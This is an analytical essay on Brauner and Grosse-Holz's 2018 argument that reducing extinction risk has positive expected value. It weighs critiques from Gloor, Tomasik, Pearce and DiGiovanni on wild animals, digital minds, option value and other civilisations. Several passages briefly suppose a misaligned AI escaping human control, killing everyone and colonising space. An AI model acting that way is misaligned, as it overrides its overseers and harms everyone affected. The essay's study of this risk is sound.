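# Brauner and Grosse-Holz on whether reducing extinction risk is good (2018)

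## The question, the article and its assumptions

Extinction risk reduction is work that makes human extinction less likely, for instance by preparing for engineered pandemics or lowering the chance of nuclear war. Most people assume this work is good because extinction would kill everyone alive. Its value is less clear to those who also count the welfare of all the beings who may live over the next millions or billions of years. Survival makes a vast future possible, and that future could hold a great deal of happiness, suffering, or both. If the suffering would outweigh the happiness, preventing extinction could make things worse in the long run, even if it benefits people alive today.

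In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Jan M. Brauner and Friederike M. Grosse-Holz tried to settle whether reducing extinction risk is good on balance. Their article appeared on 9 December 2018 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited resources. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement, funded the work, though the authors present the views as their own. Brauner conceived the arguments, and both wrote the text. They thank Lukas Gloor and Brian Tomasik, among others, for comments. Gloor and Tomasik are two of the writers most doubtful that preventing extinction helps to reduce suffering.

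### The basic terms

Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A future with a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20 will probably turn out well, but its expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. So someone can think a good future is more likely than a bad one and still doubt that survival is good in expectation.

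Valuing an outcome requires a view of how the lives in it contribute to its value. On the total view, a population's value is the sum of its members' welfare, so adding a happy child makes the world better even if nobody else gains, and adding a child whose life is nothing but pain makes it worse.

People with a suffering-focused view give preventing suffering much more weight than creating happiness. For example, they might refuse to create a thousand blissful lives if doing so also meant creating one life of torment. Gloor (2016), in *The case for suffering-focused ethics*, uses "suffering-focused ethics" as an umbrella term and notes that most of the views it covers are pluralistic, meaning that other things matter too. Brauner and Grosse-Holz prefer the broader word "disvalue-focused" because things other than suffering may also be bad.

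An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. The world need not be miserable overall. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (2018), Gloor gives the example of an astronomically large population in which 99 per cent of individuals do very well and 1 per cent suffer greatly, a future that many people would gladly bring about. Althaus and Gloor complained in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) that people tend to discuss extinction and utopia as if they were the only possibilities.

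Reflected preferences are the moral preferences a person would hold after ideal reflection with full information. An angler who gives fish no thought might want a fish spared after learning what it feels on the hook, and that later wish would be the angler's reflected preference. What counts as ideal reflection differs from person to person. Brauner and Grosse-Holz write that some people might want to become far more intelligent and spend millions of years in philosophical discussion, while others would keep most of their present intuitions and only learn more facts, for example about the nature of consciousness.

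### What the authors assume

The whole article rests on two moral assumptions. The first is that what happens over the coming billions of years matters so much morally that making the long-term future go well is a primary concern. The second is that we should aim to satisfy our reflected moral preferences, not just our current ones.

The assumption about reflection changes the question from whether the future would be good to whether we would find it good after reflection, and different readers may reach different answers. It also allows that later generations, having thought for longer, could be closer to our reflected preferences than we are now.

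Most of the arguments also assume consequentialism, the view that actions should be judged by the state of the world they lead to. Someone who thinks we have a duty to protect people alive today, regardless of the consequences, has a reason to prevent extinction that does not depend on any of the article's estimates.

In Parts 1.1 and 1.2, Brauner and Grosse-Holz also assume that what matters is the welfare of sentient beings, broadly understood to include pleasure and pain, the satisfaction of preferences and more complex goods. They add up welfare across beings and do not discount it for distance in time. This is the total view, though they think the arguments also hold for views close to it. The total view makes population size very important, because doubling the population at the same average welfare doubles the value, or the disvalue if average welfare is negative.

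Brauner and Grosse-Holz leave open how heavily suffering should count, and they say the answer depends mainly on this. Many suffering-focused views fit into the sum if each unit of suffering is counted several times. A view on which happiness can make up for mild pain but never for torment fits less well, because no fixed multiplier captures it.

### Why "a future with humanity" means space colonisation

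Given these assumptions, Brauner and Grosse-Holz take "a future with humanity" to mean a future in which humans or their successors settle space. They reason that the part of the universe a civilisation could settle seems very large, so a spacefaring future would probably contain far more beings than one confined to Earth. They also think colonisation is not too unlikely if humanity survives.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a surviving humanity had a 1 per cent chance of colonising space, and a colonised future held a million times as many beings as an Earthbound one. About 10,000 of every 10,001 expected future beings would then live in colonised futures. Unless the chance of colonisation is tiny, the expected value of the future depends mostly on how good or bad colonised futures would be.

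Brauner and Grosse-Holz define colonisation broadly, as any settlement of space that starts from human civilisation. This includes settlement in which neither biological humans nor human values play a part, for example because people lost control of a superintelligent AI that then spread through space by itself. The definition matters when comparing risks, because an AI takeover could still happen after humanity avoids a deadly pandemic, and an estimate of the value of survival has to include that possibility.

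An appendix considers the case where humanity stays on Earth. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give this case little weight, partly because so few of the beings they expect to exist would live in it, and partly because a humanity that avoids extinction may well settle space by default. If humanity did stay, they think reducing extinction risk would be good on most welfarist views. This is fairly obvious to anyone who thinks humans matter much more than animals, except antinatalists (who think it wrong to bring new people into existence) and people with similar views.

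For people who give animals real moral weight, the argument depends mainly on wild animals, because they vastly outnumber farmed ones and factory farming may not last indefinitely. So far humanity has affected wild animals mainly by destroying their habitat, which reduces their numbers, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect this to continue as the human population grows. People also kill many wild animals directly, but wild generations are short, so the animals that never come into existence probably matter more to the total. This reduction is an improvement if wild animals' lives contain more suffering than happiness, but a harm if their lives are good on the whole. In the second case, Brauner and Grosse-Holz can only hope that a richer and better-informed humanity would one day improve the lives of the remaining animals, as people already do on a small scale by vaccinating them.

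That second branch is weaker. It also contrasts awkwardly with the main case, because misery in nature counts in favour of human survival if people stay on Earth and crowd wildlife out, but against it if they take wildlife to other planets.

### Suffering-focused positions before the article

Several people had looked at extinction from a suffering-focused standpoint before Brauner and Grosse-Holz wrote their article. A long footnote quotes Gloor, Tomasik and the philosopher David Pearce. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say the three agree that, from a purely suffering-focused perspective, it is unclear whether reducing extinction risk is good or bad. That summary is accurate but incomplete, because the three also disagree quite a lot.

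Gloor writes about "downside-focused" views, which in practice mainly recommend making bad things less likely. He imagines two kinds of future, each with a 10 per cent chance. In one, life on Earth goes on indefinitely as it is today, with all its suffering. In the other, space colonisation goes very wrong and produces suffering on a cosmic scale. Turning every future of the first kind into a paradise would prevent far less suffering than making the second kind one percentage point less likely. Human extinction would make colonisation and its dangers much less likely. It would also end any hope of relieving suffering elsewhere in the universe, but Gloor thinks there is probably little to relieve, since the observable universe looks empty.

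Whether preventing a disaster is good then depends on its effects. A pandemic or nuclear war might end humanity and so prevent colonisation, or survivors might rebuild, perhaps with worse values and more conflict, and colonise space anyway. Gloor puts the chance that such a catastrophe would only delay colonisation at roughly 80 to 93 per cent, and concludes that preventing all risk from biotechnology and nuclear war would make colonisation 10 to 20 per cent more likely. This holds only if a catastrophe would otherwise have happened, but the same condition applies to the benefits of prevention, so it does not affect his comparison.

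On the other side, he counts a more stable world, fewer arms races and better values as benefits, but he tentatively judges that they are not enough. For downside-focused people, work against extinction is "unpromising", and some of it may be harmful.

Gloor makes an exception for AI. A superintelligent AI that replaced humanity would probably colonise space itself, and if it were indifferent to suffering, it might create suffering minds wherever they were even slightly useful. Making AI share human values is therefore probably good from this perspective too, although he worries about near misses, where an AI gets human values almost right and the result is worse than if it had ignored them. He also says that people with downside-focused views should not try to make extinction more likely, both because they should cooperate with other people, who care a great deal about survival, and because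 their own moral views might be wrong.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), Tomasik argued that even pure negative utilitarians, who count only the reduction of suffering, might want to prevent catastrophes. He reasoned that most catastrophes would leave survivors, and that the wars and rivalry that followed could lead to a reckless race to build AI. In a note of July 2015 he withdrew much of this argument, because some dangers, such as malicious biotechnology, now seemed to him to have a real chance of killing everyone, relative to their chance of merely causing chaos. He no longer supported efforts to reduce extinction risks other than those from AI. Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote this note but omit his reason for excepting AI, which is that most advanced AIs would themselves colonise space and spread suffering. The omission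 matters little because they make the same exception in their own text.

This rests on a gloomier forecast than Gloor's. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) puts the probability that colonisation by humans or post-humans would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70 per cent. The figure is a personal judgement and does not count happiness. He fears that people will carry wildlife to other planets, run simulations whose inhabitants can suffer, and use computer programs complex enough to feel pain. His most general reason is that life on a planet's surface captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilisation that harnessed much more could run vastly more minds, and total suffering would rise unless it were extremely rare among them. Even so, Tomasik advises against fighting those who want to settle space. He would rather bargain with them, accepting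 colonisation in return for stronger safeguards against suffering.

Pearce is a negative utilitarian who reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In the passage that Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote, he warns against naively inferring that a negative utilitarian would welcome extinction, because only humans or their successors could ever phase out the cruelty in the rest of the living world. He still held this view in Pearce and Joy's interview *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On* (2025), where he says he does not want to destroy the world, although he thinks that non-existence would have been better than life as evolution has made it. He wants to rewrite the genetics of suffering, and he expects people who can choose their own capacity for happiness to keep choosing more of it.

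Much of the disagreement between Pearce and Tomasik is about facts. Tomasik doubts that humanity would send what Pearce calls "cosmic rescue missions" to suffering animals on other planets, or that there are many such animals to rescue, and he thinks spreading life would be easier than saving it. Pearce holds that ordinary digital computers cannot be conscious, which would remove simulations and suffering programs from Tomasik's list. He concedes that this is a minority view and that his project would look very different if he were wrong.

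### The article's structure and its two claims

The article has three parts. Part 1 estimates the value of space colonisation by humans or their successors, provisionally assuming that the universe would otherwise stay empty. Part 2 drops that assumption, and part 3 considers the other long-term effects of efforts to reduce extinction risk. Brauner and Grosse-Holz judge that the expected value of these efforts is positive on most consequentialist views, ranging from neutral on some to extremely positive on others.

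In the heading of their conclusion, Brauner and Grosse-Holz limit this claim to extinction from causes other than AI, where the case is harder to make. The "neutral" end of their range is also more favourable than what Gloor and Tomasik wrote, since Gloor allowed that some of this work might do harm. Brauner and Grosse-Holz arrive at "neutral" from considerations in parts 2 and 3 that they think even a strongly suffering-focused reader should accept.

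Brauner and Grosse-Holz also claim that work against extinction should be a key part of the portfolio of effective altruists who want to improve the long-term future. A positive expected value does not establish this, because something can be worth doing and still be a poor use of additional money or time. To support this priority, they argue that we know of specific risks this century and have reasonably good ideas for reducing them, and that averting an extinction event would make a difference for millions of years. As a broad generalisation, they think that improving today's values in the hope that those values last is less urgent and less certain to have an effect. They admit that they do not know how large these differences are and cannot give a definitive answer. For people with very disvalue-focused views, they think projects that aim to improve the future without making survival a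 primary goal are probably more attractive.

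## Would a future shaped by humans be good? Present trends and future values

Brauner and Grosse-Holz start part 1 with the simplest forecast of the long-term future, which is that it will resemble the present on a larger scale. They imagine that humanity as we know it settles space and takes farmed animals and wildlife along. They leave digital minds out of this estimate and admit that it may be too simple, because a civilisation able to cross interstellar distances would probably be very different from ours.

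### Extrapolating from the present

Brauner and Grosse-Holz judge that human lives are good on the whole. In many countries, far more people remember feeling enjoyment or love than pain or depression. Americans asked at various moments how happy they were gave an average answer of 65 out of 100, and suicide accounts for only 1.7 per cent of deaths in the United States. They consider people's reports about their own lives only moderate evidence, since people may be too optimistic. Someone whose life is mostly misery may also carry on for the sake of their children. Total human welfare could still be negative if the worst-off suffer much more intensely than the majority enjoy themselves.

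Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect human lives to improve, because violence has declined and knowledge has grown. But reported happiness has barely risen recently, and mental health problems have become more common. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* similarly think fast progress in AI could add ten years to life expectancy and make people richer without making them happier.

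Farmed animals probably have bad lives on average, since 93 per cent of them live on factory farms. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect these farms to shrink or become more humane as people's moral concern widens and meat substitutes get cheaper, though they note that meat consumption per head has risen for more than fifty years. In a long 2021 critique of the article, Anthony DiGiovanni finds this forecast plausible but not very reassuring. He argues that someone in 1921 who trusted moral progress to prevent any great increase in human-caused suffering would have been badly wrong. He thinks the same could happen with artificial minds, which are even stranger to us than animals.

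Wild animals are harder to assess. Using Tomasik's estimates, Brauner and Grosse-Holz count about 10,000 wild vertebrates and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders for every human. Most small animals live very briefly and die painfully, so they think that on most welfarist views the total welfare of wild animals is probably negative, though they stress how little anyone knows about it. They expect fewer wild animals per human in future, even if people take wildlife to other planets, because wild populations have been shrinking.

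Adding all this up requires deciding how much a beetle's experience counts compared with a person's. Brauner and Grosse-Holz built a numerical model in which a colonised future came out good when they weighted each being by its number of neurons, but bad when they used the square root of that number.

An invented example, much simpler than their model, shows why. Suppose there is one human with 86 billion neurons and a welfare of +1, and 100,000 insects, each with 100,000 neurons and a welfare of −1. Weighted by neuron count, the human contributes +86 billion and the insects −10 billion, so the total is +76 billion. Weighting by the square root of neuron count instead reduces the human's weight to about 293,000 and each insect's to about 316. The insects now contribute about −31.6 million, more than a hundred times as much as the human, so the total is negative even though no one's welfare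 has changed. This happens because the square root narrows the gap in weight between large and small brains, and there are many more insects.

The ratio of insects to people matters too. In the example, even the plain neuron count gives a negative total once there are more than 860,000 insects per person, and today there are at least 100 million. So unless insect lives are much less bad than the example assumes, a positive result requires both a steep fall in that ratio and a weighting that favours big brains. Brauner and Grosse-Holz list the ratio among the low-confidence assumptions that could flip the sign of their result. The others are the moral weight of insects, how good or bad human and insect lives are, and the chance that humanity will eventually improve life in the wild.

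Later work has not settled how to weight the animals. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compared the moral weight of different species between 2021 and 2022, found no straightforward evidence that neuron counts reliably predict the capacities that matter for welfare. Its summary, *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn’t Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight*, recommends combining them with other measures rather than using them alone or dropping them. *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations* applies an adjustable exponent to the neuron count, where 1 gives the plain count and 0.5 its square root. In the invented example, the sign changes at an exponent of about 0.84, and nobody has good grounds for saying whether the right exponent is higher or lower.

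DiGiovanni worries more about the amount of wildlife that colonisation could create. Even a 0.0001 per cent (one-in-a-million) chance that people populate a million Earth-sized planets with wildlife, or run simulations on the same scale, would add one Earth of wildlife in expectation. On a suffering-focused view, that would cancel the benefit of surviving humans ending all animal suffering on our own planet. He doubts that they would end it, since even many ethical vegans object to intervening in nature. The arithmetic is right, but the probability is a guess, and the result is proportional to it. At one in a hundred million, the expected addition would be a hundredth of an Earth.

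Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that extrapolating present trends leaves it unclear whether the future would be good or bad. They also doubt the method, because it projects from 200 years of industrial history to perhaps 500 million years on Earth and far longer elsewhere. People who tried this in the past might not have considered animals, or known that there was a universe to settle.

### What future agents would want

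The more general argument starts from technology's power to give people what they want, and does not depend on the future resembling the present. Future agents will probably have much more powerful tools than ours, which could do great good or great harm. Much of the harm that technology does today is a by-product. For example, people developed factory farming because they wanted meat, not because they wanted animals to suffer. If future agents can shape the world as they like, how good the future is will depend a lot on what they want for others.

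Brauner and Grosse-Holz call such wishes other-regarding preferences, meaning preferences about the world that don't depend on any effect on the agent who holds them. For example, parents want their children to be happy even if the parents would never find out. Natural selection might eventually favour agents who want only power for themselves, but an appendix gives two reasons to doubt this. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that selection will favour patience rather than selfishness, because an altruist who plans far ahead will also gather resources and resist selfish rivals. A well-coordinated civilisation could also stop the selection. DiGiovanni replies that patient agents need not be kind. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips could plan for the very long term, and so could a dictator who found a way to live indefinitely.

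The main step in the argument is to compare future agents' other-regarding preferences with those we would have after reflection. The two are parallel if future agents value what we would value after reflection, orthogonal if they care about things we are neutral about, and anti-parallel if they value exactly what we disvalue. Agents who care about moral reflection will have more time, knowledge and intelligence for it than we have, so Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect their preferences to be closer to parallel. Agents who do not reflect, or whose values drift, could end up caring about almost anything. Their preferences would probably be orthogonal, because there are vastly more ways to care about something else than to want the exact opposite. For example, an AI that values only paperclips has no particular aversion to flourishing lives, just as we have none to paperclips.

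Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider what would happen if present human values carried over into the future. They think kind preferences are much more common today than cruel and vengeful ones, though both exist. Most people would rather that others were happy, all else equal, and societies have rules against hurting people but not against helping them. If 5 per cent of a population wanted to torment some group and 95 per cent objected, the law would probably stop many of the 5 per cent. They admit that the balance is hard to quantify.

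DiGiovanni's main objection is that selection also shapes what people think is good. Species and cultures that doubted whether life was worth living would leave fewer descendants, so any civilisation that lasts will probably be inclined to spread life and accept the suffering that comes with it. The future could then match what most people today would want on reflection and still be bad. This objection has little force for readers who share the majority's reflected values, because the article assumes that satisfying those values is the goal. It matters more to people who expect that reflection would make them more concerned with suffering than their descendants will be, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz concede that their whole argument is less relevant to anyone with very unusual reflected preferences. But if DiGiovanni is right about the bias, it has presumably shaped our own intuitions too,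 including those we would start reflecting from.

### The welfare of sentient tools

Powerful agents would probably live well, since they could look after themselves and would benefit from cooperating. But they might be a small minority. Powerful agents could create sentient tools, which are beings that can feel but have no power, such as farmed animals, worker robots, or simulated minds used for experiments and entertainment. If digital minds are possible, there could be enormous numbers of them.

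Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that agents who were indifferent to their sentient tools would affect them only through random side effects. The tools' welfare would then depend on how well they fare by default. For animals the default may be negative, because evolution seems to have made pain more intense than pleasure. A single injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal can improve them nearly as much. Designed minds would not be under the same pressure. They also think that a little concern for sentient tools could prevent much of their suffering, since the tools' makers could probably avoid most of it while keeping most of the productivity.

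In the article's comments, a reader named Michael asked whether "in expectation random" meant zero on average, and Brauner confirmed that it did. Michael thought the average should be negative. Indifference to chickens has led to cramped cages, disease, live boiling and breeding that causes chronic pain, and he expected that their wild relatives, red junglefowl, have better lives. He thought digital minds could suffer similarly. Developers may create them with search methods that resemble evolution and, because these methods are expensive, reuse the resulting minds in harsher conditions than they were optimised for.

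Brauner answered that a life in harsher conditions could still be good overall, and that we know very little about how anyone will make or use tools in the far future, which was one reason for assuming zero welfare. Michael pointed out that any group of tools with zero total welfare adds nothing to the sum. The value of the future could therefore be extremely sensitive to the size and welfare of the remaining groups, such as tools in harsh conditions and minds optimised for pleasure or pain. Brauner called these very good points and agreed that this part of the article was speculative and that one could easily reach a different conclusion. He still thought the argument favoured preventing extinction, because it depended more on whether future agents would share our values.

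Michael's argument seems stronger. Ignorance justifies a wide range of estimates, but not centring them on zero when the largest known case of indifference combined with optimisation has gone badly. The article's footnotes also make it harder to believe that a little concern makes a large difference. Most people around the world say they care about the welfare of farmed animals, yet factory farming continues, although the authors note that people may care much less than they say.

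Experts also disagree about the likely welfare of digital minds. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people from digital minds research, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. Fifty-two of them estimated the total welfare of all digital minds ten years after the first one appears, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive). The median was 5 and the mean 4.4, and 20 per cent expected a negative total. Optimists thought that developers might design minds to be happy, or that happier minds might work and sell better. Pessimists mentioned painful training, a lack of legal protection, and users who would not realise the systems could feel anything.

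In the same survey, the median estimate was that humans would create only 37 per cent of digital minds intentionally. That weakens the hope that people will design them for happiness, because people would find it hard to look after minds they did not know they had made. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. Their question also covers only one decade, while the article is about billions of years.

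*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) raises a further difficulty: some digital minds might have strong desires but little or no conscious experience, and philosophers disagree about whether desires alone would give them much welfare. Opinions also varied widely among the 272 experts who rated the risks of AI for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). One comment was that current AI architectures are very probably irrelevant to welfare, and another was that catastrophically bad decisions about AI welfare and rights are reasonably likely in the 2030s. A participant who had published on the subject thought the group seemed "a little uncomfortable" with it.

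### Minds made for happiness or suffering

Brauner and Grosse-Holz give another reason for optimism, which could hold even if most sentient tools suffer. Some future agents might create minds purely to be happy or purely to suffer, and these minds could produce far more welfare, good or bad, than tools built for a job. For comparison, they note that the human body spends about 20 per cent of its energy on the brain, and only a small part of that on intense experience.

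Suppose, using invented figures, that a mind built for bliss produces a thousand times as much welfare per unit of energy as a tool produces suffering. Agents who spent 1 per cent of their energy on blissful minds and 99 per cent on suffering tools would then create about ten times as much happiness as suffering. Spending the same 1 per cent on minds in agony would be a disaster. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect far more resources to go to bliss than to agony, because they expect altruists to outnumber sadists. They also consider that someone might create suffering minds to blackmail altruists, but think this would use few resources, since uncooperative acts are bad for everyone.

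In a footnote, Brauner and Grosse-Holz explain that their judgement rests mainly on the belief that good futures will contain more net value than bad ones contain net disvalue. This could be true even if most futures were bad. Agents in good futures deliberately use many resources to create what we value, whereas agents in bad futures are mostly selfish or care about things we are neutral about, and almost none of them try to produce suffering. If, say, 20 per cent of futures were worth +100 and the other 80 per cent were worth −5, the expected value would be 20 − 4 = +16.

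DiGiovanni challenges this asymmetry by asking how hard it is to create value. Many people who care about the long-term future think value is complex. On their view, a good world needs freedom, variety, real relationships and more, and a world that lacks some of these is far less good. Many of them would refuse to spend their lives in a machine that gave them perfect experiences. Suffering seems simpler. DiGiovanni quotes the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who thinks a world of intense mindless pleasure would be "surely not very good", while a world of only intense physical pain would be terrible.

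If that is right, agents with good intentions could often miss what matters, while agents with no particular intentions could still cause a lot of suffering by accident. If only a tenth of the good futures in the example above get everything right and the rest are worth nothing, the expected value falls to 2 − 4 = −2. DiGiovanni accepts that the expected value could still be positive if the rare ideal futures are valuable enough. His objection also has little force for people who think happiness is valuable by itself, since they would already count a mind in simple bliss as a success. The asymmetry is therefore most doubtful for people who believe that value is complex, as many who work on extinction risk do.

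Brauner and Grosse-Holz admit that suffering minds might suffer especially intensely, and that many people give more weight to suffering the worse it gets. Even so, they think this reasoning makes colonisation look bad only on views that focus relatively strongly on disvalue. Colonisation seems positive to them on most welfarist views, though not on an overwhelming majority.

### Whether later generations could decide against colonisation

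If we cannot tell whether colonising space would be good, we could leave the decision to wiser descendants, who could refuse to colonise. Extinction would permanently remove that choice. Brauner and Grosse-Holz use "option value" to mean the benefit of keeping the choice open. This benefit is easy to overestimate because future agents would have to meet several demanding conditions at once. They would need good values and an accurate idea of what colonisation would be like, and they would have to give up large economic gains and stop every group from leaving.

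Brauner and Grosse-Holz have a larger doubt about which agents would meet these conditions. Agents wise and unselfish enough to refuse to colonise space would probably have colonised it fairly well. Most of the expected disvalue comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, such as a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with ours), and these agents would not refuse. A footnote illustrates this with made-up values for colonisation. The rows show which moral view we would hold after reflection, and the columns show who controls the future.

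| | Indifferent agents | Good agents |
|---|---|---|
| Disvalue-focused view | −100 | −10, or 0 if they can refuse |
| Balanced view | −5 | +100 |

The footnote gives even odds for each uncertainty, so each of the four cases has a probability of one quarter. Without the option to refuse, the expected value is (−100 − 10 − 5 + 100) / 4 = −3.75. With it, good agents who discover that the disvalue-focused view is right don't colonise space, so −10 becomes 0 and the expected value rises by 2.5 to −1.25. It stays negative because indifferent agents colonise space whatever we would have wanted. If they could also be relied on to refrain, both of their entries would become 0 and the expected value would be +25, a gain of 28.75 over having no option to refuse. Good agents alone achieve less than a tenth of that gain.

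Brauner and Grosse-Holz also modelled option value, assuming a 90 per cent chance that the future's value lies between −0.9 and 0.9 in arbitrary units. In their model, the option was worth 0.07. If the possible values follow a bell curve centred on zero, a perfectly reliable refusal of every bad future would be worth about 0.22. They call option value "fairly moderate" and say it is higher for people who are unsure about their moral views but trust future agents to reflect well, and disappears for people whose main worry is that those agents will not be altruistic.

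Other writers have since reached the same conclusion. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, argues that option value exists only in futures where humanity is both able and motivated to change course, and that those futures would probably be good already. Rozendal adds that the option could also do harm, because a small, determined group might end humanity when its prospects were excellent. A 2023 forum post, *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, raises the question of why a world would be so dystopian if its inhabitants could reflect and coordinate well enough to end it. Neither source is independent of Brauner and Grosse-Holz, since Rozendal's thesis cites them on this point and the post quotes them at length.

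The post also quotes DiGiovanni, who points out that settlers separated by astronomical distances would find it hard to agree on anything later, so the option might be lost once colonisation begins. One commenter doubted that the future would be good even if people did reflect, because humans who had thought carefully might still endorse harsh retribution or accept enormous suffering for the sake of enormous happiness.

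Part 1 therefore gives more reason to expect that deliberate cruelty will be rare than that indifference will be harmless. Present trends cannot settle the matter while nobody knows how to weigh an insect against a person, and an argument about what agents want is little help in predicting the side effects of their getting it. In the comments, Brauner told another critic that he did not find the argument from future preferences very strong on its own. He put more weight on the later parts of the article, which depend less on predicting how our descendants would behave.

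## Estimates offered to suffering-focused readers: other civilisations, existing suffering and side effects

If the universe would be empty without colonisation, anyone who expects colonisation to do more harm than good should prefer extinction. In parts 2 and 3, Brauner and Grosse-Holz give these pessimists reasons to reconsider: another civilisation may colonise space if we don't, our descendants might relieve suffering that already exists, and efforts to prevent extinction have other effects in practice.

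### Other civilisations

If humanity died out, other life on Earth would probably survive, except after certain cosmic disasters, some nanotechnology accidents or a takeover by misaligned AI. It would then have hundreds of millions of years to evolve another technological civilisation, and extraterrestrials might also reach our part of the universe. Brauner and Grosse-Holz can only guess how compassionate such civilisations would be. But they think our reflected preferences probably depend partly on human culture and the human brain, so human successors are more likely to share them. Several readers of an early draft disagreed, and imagined that their own reflected preferences would not depend on anything specifically human.

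A footnote turns the argument into a formula. Let V be the value that human colonisation would create and D the disvalue, so that survival is worth V − D. Extinction is then worth

p × a × (V + D) × (rV/D − 1) / (rV/D + 1)

where p is the probability that others colonise space if humanity dies out. Readers can lower p to allow for latecomers reaching less of space. The factor a is the total of value and disvalue that the others would create, as a fraction of the human total, and r is their ratio of value to disvalue, as a fraction of the human ratio. The authors expect both a and r to lie between 0 and 1. The value of preventing extinction is the value of survival minus the value of extinction.

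Suppose a pessimist expects V = 40 and D = 60, and sets r, a and p to 0.5 each (all invented figures). Survival is worth −20. Other colonisers would create 50 units in total, with one unit of value for every three of disvalue, for a net value of 12.5 − 37.5 = −25. They have an even chance of existing, so extinction is worth −12.5. Preventing extinction is therefore worth −20 − (−12.5) = −7.5, which is still bad but much less bad than −20. The table adds three readers who use the same r, a and p.

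| V | D | Survival | Extinction | Preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | +60 | +8.3 | +51.7 |
| 49 | 51 | −2 | −8.8 | +6.8 |
| 40 | 60 | −20 | −12.5 | −7.5 |
| 0 | 100 | −100 | −25 | −75 |

With these settings, the mild pessimist in the second row comes to favour preventing extinction, as would anyone who puts V above about 44.7 out of 100. The optimist in the first row favours it slightly less than before. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude from their own guesses that pessimists should shift considerably and optimists moderately, so someone torn equally between the two positions should favour preventing extinction more. They assume that optimists and pessimists would rank the possible futures in the same order, which may not be true.

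The last row represents someone who gives happiness no weight. V is then zero and the formula reduces to −apD, so preventing extinction is worth −D + apD. Since neither a nor p can exceed 1, this value is never positive, and the argument can at most make survival look less bad to this reader.

That result depends heavily on the upper limit on a. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect other civilisations to care less about reducing disvalue, but they express this only through r, which has no effect when V is zero. A reader who counts only suffering might reasonably let a rise above 1, because a more callous civilisation could cause more suffering than ours, and the result would then depend entirely on a guess about civilisations nobody has observed.

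DiGiovanni gives a simpler form of the condition. If colonisation by others would be x times as bad as human colonisation, a pessimist should want to prevent extinction only if x is greater than 1/p. At even odds, colonisation by others would have to be more than twice as bad. In the table, x is 1.25 for the pessimist with V = 40 and almost 9 for the one with V = 49, who expects human colonisation to be so close to neutral that almost any bad alternative is many times worse. DiGiovanni doubts that the evidence supports such a large x. Humans have extended moral concern to strangers and partly to animals, but they have also committed genocides and built factory farms, and we have no other civilisation to compare them with.

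In 2025 Maxime Riché estimated that if Earth produced no spacefaring civilisation, others would take at least 84 per cent of the resources that Earth's would have claimed. The figure depends on evidential decision theory, in which people count what their choice reveals about the choices of others who reason exactly as they do. Universes with many civilisations contain more exact copies of us, so they get more weight. Riché thinks the claim may be mostly wrong under causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice causes.

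With p at 0.84, extinction is worth −21 to the pessimist with V = 40, and preventing it scores +1. But Riché also expects other civilisations to create about as much value as ours would with the same resources, because we are too uncertain to say how human ancestry would affect the far future. This puts r and a close to 1 in the formula, so extinction is worth 0.84 × −20 = −16.8 and preventing it scores −3.2. If Riché is right on both points, preventing extinction matters much less to both optimists and pessimists, but optimists still have reason to favour it and pessimists to oppose it.

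The formula also leaves out what happens if humans survive and meet other civilisations. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, which five people wrote in reply to the article for a red-teaming challenge, raises the possibility of wars and of blackmail with massive suffering in simulations. One of the five adds that if humanity is more likely than the average species to create a misaligned AI, it might be better to leave space to someone else. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider a similar idea, that intelligent ants might coordinate better than people and so keep control of their AI. They set it aside because it needs very specific judgements, but the same could be said of r.

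### Misaligned AI as a successor

A misaligned AI that killed everyone would probably colonise space itself, so p is close to 1 in this case. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that, on nearly all moral views, colonisation inspired by human values would be better than colonisation by an AI that did not care about the minds it made. This gives pessimists in particular an extra reason to work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. With p = 1, the pessimist with V = 40 values extinction at −25 and survival at −20, so preventing extinction is worth +5.

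This doesn't work for someone who counts only suffering, unless the AI would cause more of it than humans would. The article gives little evidence for that. Brauner and Grosse-Holz even say in a footnote that colonisation by an AI or by extraterrestrials might often look neutral to us, because their values would differ so much from ours. Tomasik (2014), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, leaves open whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would create more suffering. DiGiovanni, who cites this essay, finds it plausible, though "very tentatively so", that unaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans. It is safer to claim only that preventing an AI takeover adds no new coloniser, whereas preventing a deadly pandemic may well add one.

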